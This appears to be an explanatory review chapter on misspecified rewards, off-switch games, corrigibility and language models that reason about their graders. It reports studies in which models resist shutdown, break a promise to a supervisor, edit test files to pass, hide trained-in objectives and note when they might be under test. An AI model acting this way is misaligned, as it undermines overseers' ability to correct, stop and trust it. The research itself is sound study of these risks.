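A robot that maximises its average reward drives over the lava. Like the assistant that has nothing more to learn, it acts as if it were certain that the average reward is correct, and here that reward gives lava a penalty of 6. It would go around the lava only if the dangerous candidate's penalty were more than 13.

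Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the way round. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which the robot learns from a demonstration instead of a written reward. One square on a small grid has an unknown reward. When the robot plans with the average reward, it values the route through that square at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it goes through. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the uncertain reward, the value of the route through the square falls to 2.7, so the robot goes round.

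If the probabilities in the lava example are right, the direct route is better by one point on average than going round the lava, so the program that takes it is better by the standard of bounded optimality. The argument for going round is that the probabilities for lava are only initial guesses, which Alice's reward did nothing to improve. The same caution also keeps the robot away from good things it has never seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold.

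Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. Suppose the harmless candidate subtracts a further 20 from every route on every map. Its ranking of the routes stays the same, but its values become −24 for the direct route and −30 for the way round. These are now the worst cases, so the robot drives over the lava. One remedy is to measure every route against the robot's behaviour on the training map. The dirt route there is worth −26 under the harmless candidate and −6 under the dangerous one. Subtracting these figures gives the direct route a worst case of −8 and the way round a worst case of −4, so the robot again takes the way round. Of the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, average behaviour on the training map worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of their training and test maps.

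*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains the agent against many possible rewards, but its set consists of every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The researchers compared how often lava was touched by robots that used the inference and worst-case planning, and by one that followed the proxy literally.

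Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean planning a route for every reward Alice might have written, so the paper uses two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. In the other, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under the proxy, treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

In the simplest test, the robot had a separate label for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A literal robot might drive to the lava to collect the reward for reaching the target. The cautious robot did not know which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it preferred a target that both sensors recognised. In both tests, the robots that used inference touched lava less often than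 the literal one.

Real robots rarely have a label for a danger their designers forgot. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a label, drawn from a different distribution for each kind of terrain. Alice had 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares, and none of lava. She fitted a linear formula that predicted a square's reward from its 50 numbers, aiming for +1 on the target, +0.1 on dirt and −0.2 on grass. Many other formulas would have produced the same behaviour on the training map while giving lava a low value. The robot took these formulas into account and avoided lava about as well as it had with labels.

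All the robots did much worse when Alice instead trained a classifier to sort squares into grass, dirt and target, and attached the rewards to its output. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava square as a target. The robot then had to work out its uncertainty about lava from the classifier's output, which had lost much of the evidence that lava was different.

Alice was simulated in all these tests, and another NIPS reviewer asked to see the method used on a real problem with a reward from a person.

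### Asking the designer to choose

The robot could also ask about what it doesn't know. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer answers a series of questions, each time choosing from a small set of rewards. After each answer, the program updates its probabilities with the same formula, counting only the rewards in that set as alternatives.

In their example, a program buys flights for Alice, who would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the program picks the best flight on its training list, a non-stop one for 7 dollars, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights. The original method learns only that this flight was the best on the list. In the active version, she chooses between two rewards, one that would pick a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would pick an 8-dollar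 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the second reward shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than 2 dollars to her.

Comparing inferior options can reveal information that naming the best one does not. If there are five possible rewards, there are five possible answers to which is best, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete order, which has 120 possibilities. In simulations with artificial designers, Mindermann and colleagues found that the program did better in new environments than with the original method after as few as five small questions, even if they were chosen at random. Choosing the most informative questions helped further.

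These questions would not have helped with the lava, because Alice answers them by looking at behaviour in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent there. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot therefore collects the environments it meets in use and asks about those. When Liampas introduced new features in each batch of environments, the robot learned their weights after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Meanwhile it planned cautiously, sometimes so cautiously that it stayed near its starting point and ignored its goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

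### When a fixed proxy leads to disaster

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The true reward and the proxy depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
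- The agent then learns the environment and finds the best policy by the proxy.
- The true reward is statistically independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning about one gives no information about another.

They call performance catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold, V†, set between two baselines. The higher baseline is an untrained humanoid robot that moves its joints at random. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward and might rearrange the whole world.

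Let q be slightly above the average true reward from maximising the best proxy that contains no information about the true reward. (The exact figure adds half a standard deviation.) Let p be the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the possible environments. To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

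bits of information about the true reward. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to bring about a particular safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

If V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could supply. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the theorem predicts disaster therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

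Treating the proxy as evidence does not by itself avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent does at least as well if it replaces the proxy with the average true reward given the proxy. But the bound still applies, because calculation cannot add information the designer never supplied. Worst-case planning doesn't avoid the problem either if its reference point comes from the training map, since it also turns the written reward into a fixed score for each route.

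The last assumption does not hold in Lavaland, where a few weights determine the value of every route. Information about one route is therefore also information about others, and a short message can describe the whole reward. So the robot's success in Lavaland is consistent with the theorem. Real preferences probably lie between Lavaland and the theorem's assumption. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, but still assume that the groups are independent of one another.

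They suggest two remedies. The first is to limit how far the agent can depart from a harmless starting policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can then still improve on that policy. The second, which their theorem does not cover, is for the agent to keep learning what the designer wants while it works. Liampas's robot does this, so its designer can judge the situations that actually arise instead of ranking every possible outcome beforehand.

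### What the robot has to know

Inverse reward design requires the robot to know the context in which its designer wrote the reward. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Alice's training map also had a four-square route with one lava square. Her reward, which gives −1 for lava, would have sent the robot along that route, for a true value of −4 if lava is harmless and −14 if it is dangerous. A reward that penalised lava would have sent it along the dirt, for −6. If Alice had only these two rewards to choose from, the probability that she would leave out the lava penalty is 0.88 if lava is harmless and 0.0003 if it is dangerous. The robot would conclude that the chance of danger is about 1 in 2,600. If it then planned for the worst of 100 sampled rewards, the sample would include one that treats lava as dangerous less than 4 percent of the time.

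The formula also treats Alice's errors as random slips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes to later work.

Finally, as in an assistance game, the robot's candidates must include the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees each square only as amounts of red, green and blue, and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of those amounts. Orange is halfway between red and yellow, so every such reward values an orange square at the average of a red one and a yellow one. If the robot has learned that red and yellow squares are harmless, all its remaining candidates will treat orange lava as harmless too, and planning for the worst of them will not keep the robot out of the lava.

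## A robot deciding whether to let itself be switched off

If all of a robot's candidate rewards treat orange lava as harmless, the robot will drive into it unless someone switches it off first. But a capable robot might disable its off switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the robot would have a reason to do this even if it didn't value its own survival.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that a robot's uncertainty about what the human wants can give it a reason to leave its off switch alone. Critics object that the robot loses this reason once it is no longer uncertain.

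### The game and its main theorem

The robot is considering one action, worth u to the human. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, without consulting the human. It can defer by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. As in any assistance game, both players receive the same payoff.

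| Robot's choice | Human would press the switch | Human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | u | u |
| Defer | 0 | u |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(u) be the probability that the human allows an action worth u. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(u)u] − max(E[u], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs.

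A rational human allows the action if u is zero or more and presses the switch if u is negative. Let G be the average gain, counting every negative u as 0, and let L be the average loss, counting every positive u as 0. Acting is then worth G − L and deferring is worth G, so

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, G and L are both positive and deferring is strictly better.

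Suppose the robot believes that u is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The action is good with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average, so G is 18. It is bad with probability 0.4 and then loses 20 on average, so L is 8. Acting at once is worth 10, deferring is worth 18, and Δ is 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information, by which free information cannot lower the expected score of someone who uses it rationally. Before the action has any effect, the human's choice reveals whether u is positive, and in the example this information is worth 8 points.

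The switch is informative only because the human's choice depends on u. If lightning, rather than the human, switched the robot off half the time, deferring would be worth 5, compared with 10 for acting. The incentive to defer, Δ, also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain about u. For a normally distributed belief with a mean of 10, Δ is 3.96 if the standard deviation is 20, 0.83 if it is 10, and 0.04 if it is 5.

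A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off by programming it to distrust what it learns, but this would make the robot less useful. The human can only accept or reject what the robot proposes, and a robot that learned nothing would not know what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

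### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. With the same belief, deferring is worth

0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7,

which is still well above 10. Acting at once becomes the better choice only if the human errs more than about 31 percent of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends this calculation to arbitrary beliefs and allows different error rates for good and bad actions. In the example, deferring is worth 0.9 less if the human wrongly stops 5 percent of good actions, and 0.4 less if the human lets through 5 percent of bad ones.

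Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they showed that

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(u) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a human who can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is the value that would be lost if the human overruled the robot equally often but at random.

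One example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. A responsible designer would therefore not give the toddler an off switch.

### What happens when the robot has learned enough

Suppose the robot goes on learning about the human, and its belief narrows around the same average of 10.

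| Robot believes u is between | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 and 60 | 10 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| −20 and 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| −6 and 26 | 10 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| 8 and 12 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the robot gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses half a point by deferring to an ordinary one. It would already have stopped deferring to the ordinary human when its belief became slightly narrower than −6 to 26, when it still put the chance that the action was harmful at almost 19 percent.

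Once the robot believes that u is between 8 and 12, seeing the human reach for the switch does not change what it believes about u. The human is equally likely to press the switch by mistake for every value in that range, so pressing it is not evidence for one value over another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay reporting an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates it with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its programmers realise their mistake and try to switch it off. They point out that people know the colour and the machine doesn't yet, so it might do better to leave the future to people. The machine asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and has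 no further reason to defer.

A robot that foresees this may resist from the start. In the original game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose the robot can also disable the switch, study the human until it knows u, and then act only if u is positive. With the original belief, this plan is worth 18, compared with 16.7 for deferring to a human who errs 5 percent of the time. The robot will therefore disable the switch if studying the human lowers its payoff by less than 1.3 points, even though it is still very uncertain about u.

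If the robot's beliefs are sound, this is good for the human, who receives the higher score. But they may be wrong. Suppose the robot believes that u is between 8 and 12 when it is −40. Acting at once loses 40 points, while deferring to the same human loses only 2 on average. Compared with acting at once, deferring scores half a point less if the belief is right and 38 points more if it is wrong. A designer should therefore want the robot to defer if the chance of such an error is more than 1 in 77. A robot that recognised the same chance of error would defer too. Whether uncertainty makes the robot defer thus depends on whether its beliefs allow for the ways its designer may have gone wrong.

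### The price of obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should sometimes disobey. In their model, a human repeatedly gives orders, and the robot learns from them what the human wants and decides whether to follow each one. They prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

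The result changes if the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys too little, and may do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more than it should, but still does better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots richer models than they seem to need, so that they err on the side of obedience.

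They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. A robot that acts on the reward that best explains the human's orders should follow the first order it receives, unless no reward it can represent would make that order the best choice. If its model favors refusing early orders, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should obey.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the mistake is in the robot's reward formula. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot values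 the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human orders.

Even with perfect orders, the average score is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

The last term comes from the 5 percent of cases in which the robot is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has set off towards the risky action but before the damage. This does not help, because the faulty robot expects more from continuing than from shutting down. It is uncertain about θ, but both values give it a reason to continue.

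If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can make the game worth playing by ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. This earns 1 from the nine robots in ten that work and 0 from the faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route around the place where the shutdown order works, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

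Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on the robot having correct beliefs and a correct reward formula. The check that Milli and colleagues propose can also fail. Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. It sees the human repeatedly choose the good one, concludes that it can predict the human perfectly, and then performs the bad one every time.

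### Russell's replies

In the 2022 exchange, Russell agrees that a machine with a fixed, supposedly known objective won't want anyone to switch it off. But he objects that the paperclip machine is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. A well-designed machine would start with a weak prior and gradually converge on what people want. As long as it could learn more, it would act cautiously and ask permission. People might object if it disabled the switch to keep observing, so it would ask about that too, unless it was sure that doing so was harmless.

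Russell also argues that it is far easier to specify how to learn human values than to write them down, just as it is easier to write an algorithm for square roots than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. The learned objective doesn't have to be perfect. If it is close enough to the true one that people get 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they will probably still be much better off than without the machine's help.

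Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops investigating when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the objectives it still considers possible. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write. If the rule were perfect, nobody would need to switch the machine off, but if the programmers had left out a line, the machine would not let them add it.

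The essay concludes that the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that it cannot correct. The robot at the edge of the orange lava has such a model, so it has to interpret a hand on the switch as a mistake. Russell proposes giving such robots a broader set of candidate models, which would have saved this one. But designers cannot check that a set includes everything that matters, because they would have to know what they had forgotten.

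Russell's point about near misses is weaker because he judges how close an objective is to the right one by its results. A formula can be almost right and still have terrible results, as with Carey's faulty robot, which differs from a working one by a single character.

### When the human and the robot see different things

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers players who each have only part of the information. In one example, an assistant has code that will delete files from the human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

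| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average reward of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code, while the human decides as before. So even with a rational human and a shared reward, the best assistant sometimes acts without giving the human a chance to switch it off.

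Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the two can do as well as possible with the assistant always deferring, even if neither knows the full situation. They can also do as well as possible with the assistant never deferring if it knows everything relevant that the human knows.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. Again, only the assistant sees the type.

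| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always defers, the human allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If the human can see the full number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and defers on type B. The human then knows that any code the assistant asks about is type B, and stops it only on version 1.0. The average is 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant always deferred.

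When the assistant asks, it in effect tells the human that the code is type B. This would not have helped a human who couldn't tell version 1.0 from 1.1, because type B code loses more on 1.0 than it gains on 1.1. Knowing the version made the signal useful, and the assistant had to stop asking about type A to send it. However, Garber and colleagues show that better information can reduce deference even if the human infers nothing from being asked.

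An assistant that can describe everything it sees can always defer without losing anything. In the first example, it only needs to say "legacy" or "modern" for the human to make the right choice every time, and the average is 2. But if the assistant has too few messages to convey everything it sees, adding one more can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

In all these games, the assistant bypasses the switch because doing so raises the human's score. A designer who also wants the switch as protection against errors the game leaves out would have to accept a lower score, 1 instead of 1.75 in the first example without messages.

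### Learning from what people say they prefer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot its belief at the start. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot form its belief from a message the human sends. The message compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The human is boundedly rational and sometimes prefers the worse option, especially when the two are almost equally good. The robot then proposes a new recipe and decides whether to serve it, ask first, or keep to the best recipe the human already knows.

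Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, and many ordinary neural networks would not either. They conclude that designers should use methods that keep track of uncertainty. Uncertainty is necessary for deferring but not sufficient, because the robot still has to weigh it against the human's mistakes.

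The robot also has to weigh the burden of asking. If a question burdens the human at all, a robot without uncertainty will not defer even to a perfectly rational person. In the earlier example, where the robot believed u was between −40 and 60, it would stop deferring to such a person if the burden of asking exceeded 8 points.

Some people cannot rank the two options. Deferring then has a set of possible values instead of one, and the robot will defer more readily if it judges deferring by the best of these values than by the worst. The later paper by Benavoli and colleagues discusses the danger that a robot will mistake such people's indecision for irrationality. A robot that makes this mistake will have less reason to defer.

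Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's 2026 work on corrigible assistance in one round uses "corrigible" in a different sense. They call a robot corrigible if the human can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at first, and their game has no off switch. In the ideal case, the human's first move makes the robot certain of the goal. That move then has as much influence as possible, but the robot has no reason to heed a second signal that contradicts it.

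### Obedience as a separate requirement

In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues proposed making shutdown a requirement in its own right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition of a corrigible AI system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite incentives to resist. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such a system should let programmers alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as it changes.

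A designer can meet part of this requirement by making the robot indifferent to shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes this from keeping the robot uncertain about its reward, and from making it behave as if shutdown will never happen. Suppose a robot gets 10 if it stays on and 0 if it is switched off, and there is a 0.5 probability that someone will press the off button. Leaving the button alone is worth 5. Blocking it lowers the probability of shutdown to 0.1 and is worth 9, so the robot blocks it. If the designer also gives the robot 10 for being off, both choices are worth 10 and the robot has no reason to interfere.

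A small change upsets this balance. If the robot got 11 for being off, it would press the button itself. Carey points out that even with exactly 10, the robot would dismantle the button if it had some slight use for the parts. Carey also considers letting the human decide whenever the robot is indifferent. But the robot would be indifferent whenever shutdown was possible, so the human would have to make every decision in those situations.

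The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about what follows from the button being pressed or not, rather than about whether it interfered. Such an agent will try to stop the button being pressed if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what happens when somebody does. Thornley also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related negative result for agents that maximise expected reward. It assumes that being off is worth 0 for ever and that some catastrophic states still earn a positive reward, so an agent in one of those states has no reason to switch itself off.

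A designer can avoid Thornley's conclusion by making the agent care whether it interferes with the button. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. The robot first checks which options comply with the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no reward from the task can justify disobedience. Carey's faulty robot would then shut down even though it expected an average of 28 points from continuing, because the sign error affects only its reward for the task.

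The main advantage of a separate requirement over uncertainty is that the designer has to get only one small part of the robot right, instead of a whole set of beliefs about human values. Carey suggests a simple shutdown module whose code programmers could verify, and a small incentive for the robot to keep it. He thinks this could be compatible with an assistance game.

Strict priority also has drawbacks. If the robot could reduce its chance of missing a shutdown instruction from one in a billion to one in two billion, it would have to do so however much this harmed the task, unless the designer told it to ignore such small differences. The robot would also obey the button regardless of who pressed it or why, so the car would stop for the toddler. Uncertainty about the reward at least gives a robot a reason to distinguish good instructions from bad ones.

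Thorstad calls the loss of performance from such methods a safety tax, and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how strongly AI systems resist shutdown. In one study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 and 2 percent for two of these models but only to 72 percent for the third.

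Thorstad considers this weak evidence about disasters because the study used a single task with nothing harmful at stake. The models may also have misunderstood what they were supposed to do. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models to comply by requesting the next problem as usual, none resisted.

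## Language models trained on a score

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developer first trains it to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning to make it write answers that score well. The grader that assigns the scores may be a set of tests that the model's code has to pass, or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Unlike the worm-hunting bird's reward, which was part of its own program, a language model's grader usually runs outside the model. The model may still come to represent what the grader rewards, and researchers have tested whether it does since 2025.

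### How a score changes the weights

Suppose a model writes an answer y, to which it had given the probability P(y), and the grader returns a score r. The most common family of training methods, called policy gradient methods, then changes the weights w by

Δw = α r ∇log P(y).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇log P(y) is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of y fastest. Most versions also subtract an average score from r, so that answers scoring below average become less likely.

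A toy model with one weight, w, chooses between two programs and writes the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, the two are equally likely. If the model writes the first program, the program scores 1, and the learning rate α is 1, then the weight rises by 0.5 and the probability of the first program rises to 0.62. The weight update uses the score but not the rule that produced it, and the model never receives the score as an input.

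If two graders give the same score to every answer a model writes during training, training with either one produces exactly the same weights, given the same random choices. One grader might check that a program works in general, and the other that it passes ten known tests. If the model never writes a program that passes the ten tests but fails elsewhere, the scores cannot determine which standard it will follow later. That depends on factors such as the text it was trained on and which patterns the network learns most easily.

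### Habit or target

The researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misread this process when they assume a trained agent must want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, much as selection spreads a wasp's rule without giving the wasp an idea of fitness. The essay, which covers policy gradient methods, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it reliably chose the reward and skipped the pizza. Because this definition concerns only choices, an agent could meet it without representing reward.

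Turner's view predicts that models will repeat whatever worked in training, including tricks such as hard-coding the answers to tests, but not that they will abandon the task whenever the reward comes from something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) defend the opposing view in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model trained on thousands of kinds of task can succeed on nearly all of them by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, instead of learning a separate habit for each. They therefore expect capable models to learn this strategy, and more training to strengthen it. If they are right, changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour, even against its users' wishes.

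Turner once argued that a goal has to form early in training, before an agent could know about reward, just as people come to value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model has already been trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first score. Reward can therefore strengthen reasoning about reward, as it can any other reasoning that raises the score. Turner has since dropped the argument, and the two views now differ only on which patterns training strengthens.

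### A model that believed its scorer liked chocolate

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model beliefs about its scorer by training it to believe that reward models have 52 biases, all of them fictitious. *Diff Mining* (2026), which used the same model as a test case, lists some of these biases, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate, and a penalty for a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit.

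A separate habit for each bias would not explain the additional behaviours, because training had never rewarded them. The model seems to have combined a belief about what reward models score highly with a general tendency to produce it.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its biases. *Diff Mining* still found traces of them by looking for words whose predicted probabilities had changed through fine-tuning, the model's additional training. The words included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", the last of which reflects the theme that all 52 biases share.

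The experiment shows that a model can hold a description of its scorer and act on it in new cases. It does not show that ordinary training produces such a description, because the researchers supplied the beliefs and then rewarded the model for using them. The beliefs were also false, so a model's theory of its score may be wrong.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A robot that plans from a stored probability will act differently if someone changes that number. Højmark and colleagues applied the same kind of test to beliefs about graders. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers,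 its belief about the grader must be guiding it.

The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies could not imitate an example. The researchers also had to use two parties with conflicting wishes. In a preliminary version with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership wanted it too, and adopted it.

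The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but not the one trained to please users. That model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

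| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

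Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's supposed taste in code also influenced the model more as training went on. Conflicts between users, leadership and European law had about the same effect throughout, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents or authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but uncertain on some others.

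Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short problems, the grader's supposed preference between two ways of building a list shifted the choices of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and those of the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain this greater sensitivity to the grader's preference.

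These results are the strongest evidence for the second view. They also come close to meeting Turner's criterion, since the late o3 usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty instead. But a model may favour honesty for other reasons, and Turner's criterion requires reliable choices across many situations. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, though both would have to represent the grader.

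### Graders in a model's reasoning

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering in the same o3 training run. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player of a tabletop game uses knowledge that the character could not have. Metagaming became more common during training, on tests of both ability and alignment, even in tasks where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for an assumed grader.

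On the alignment tests, the share of answers mentioning that the model's alignment might be under test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no such tests. Successful cheating remained very rare throughout the training tasks, so it does not explain the increase.

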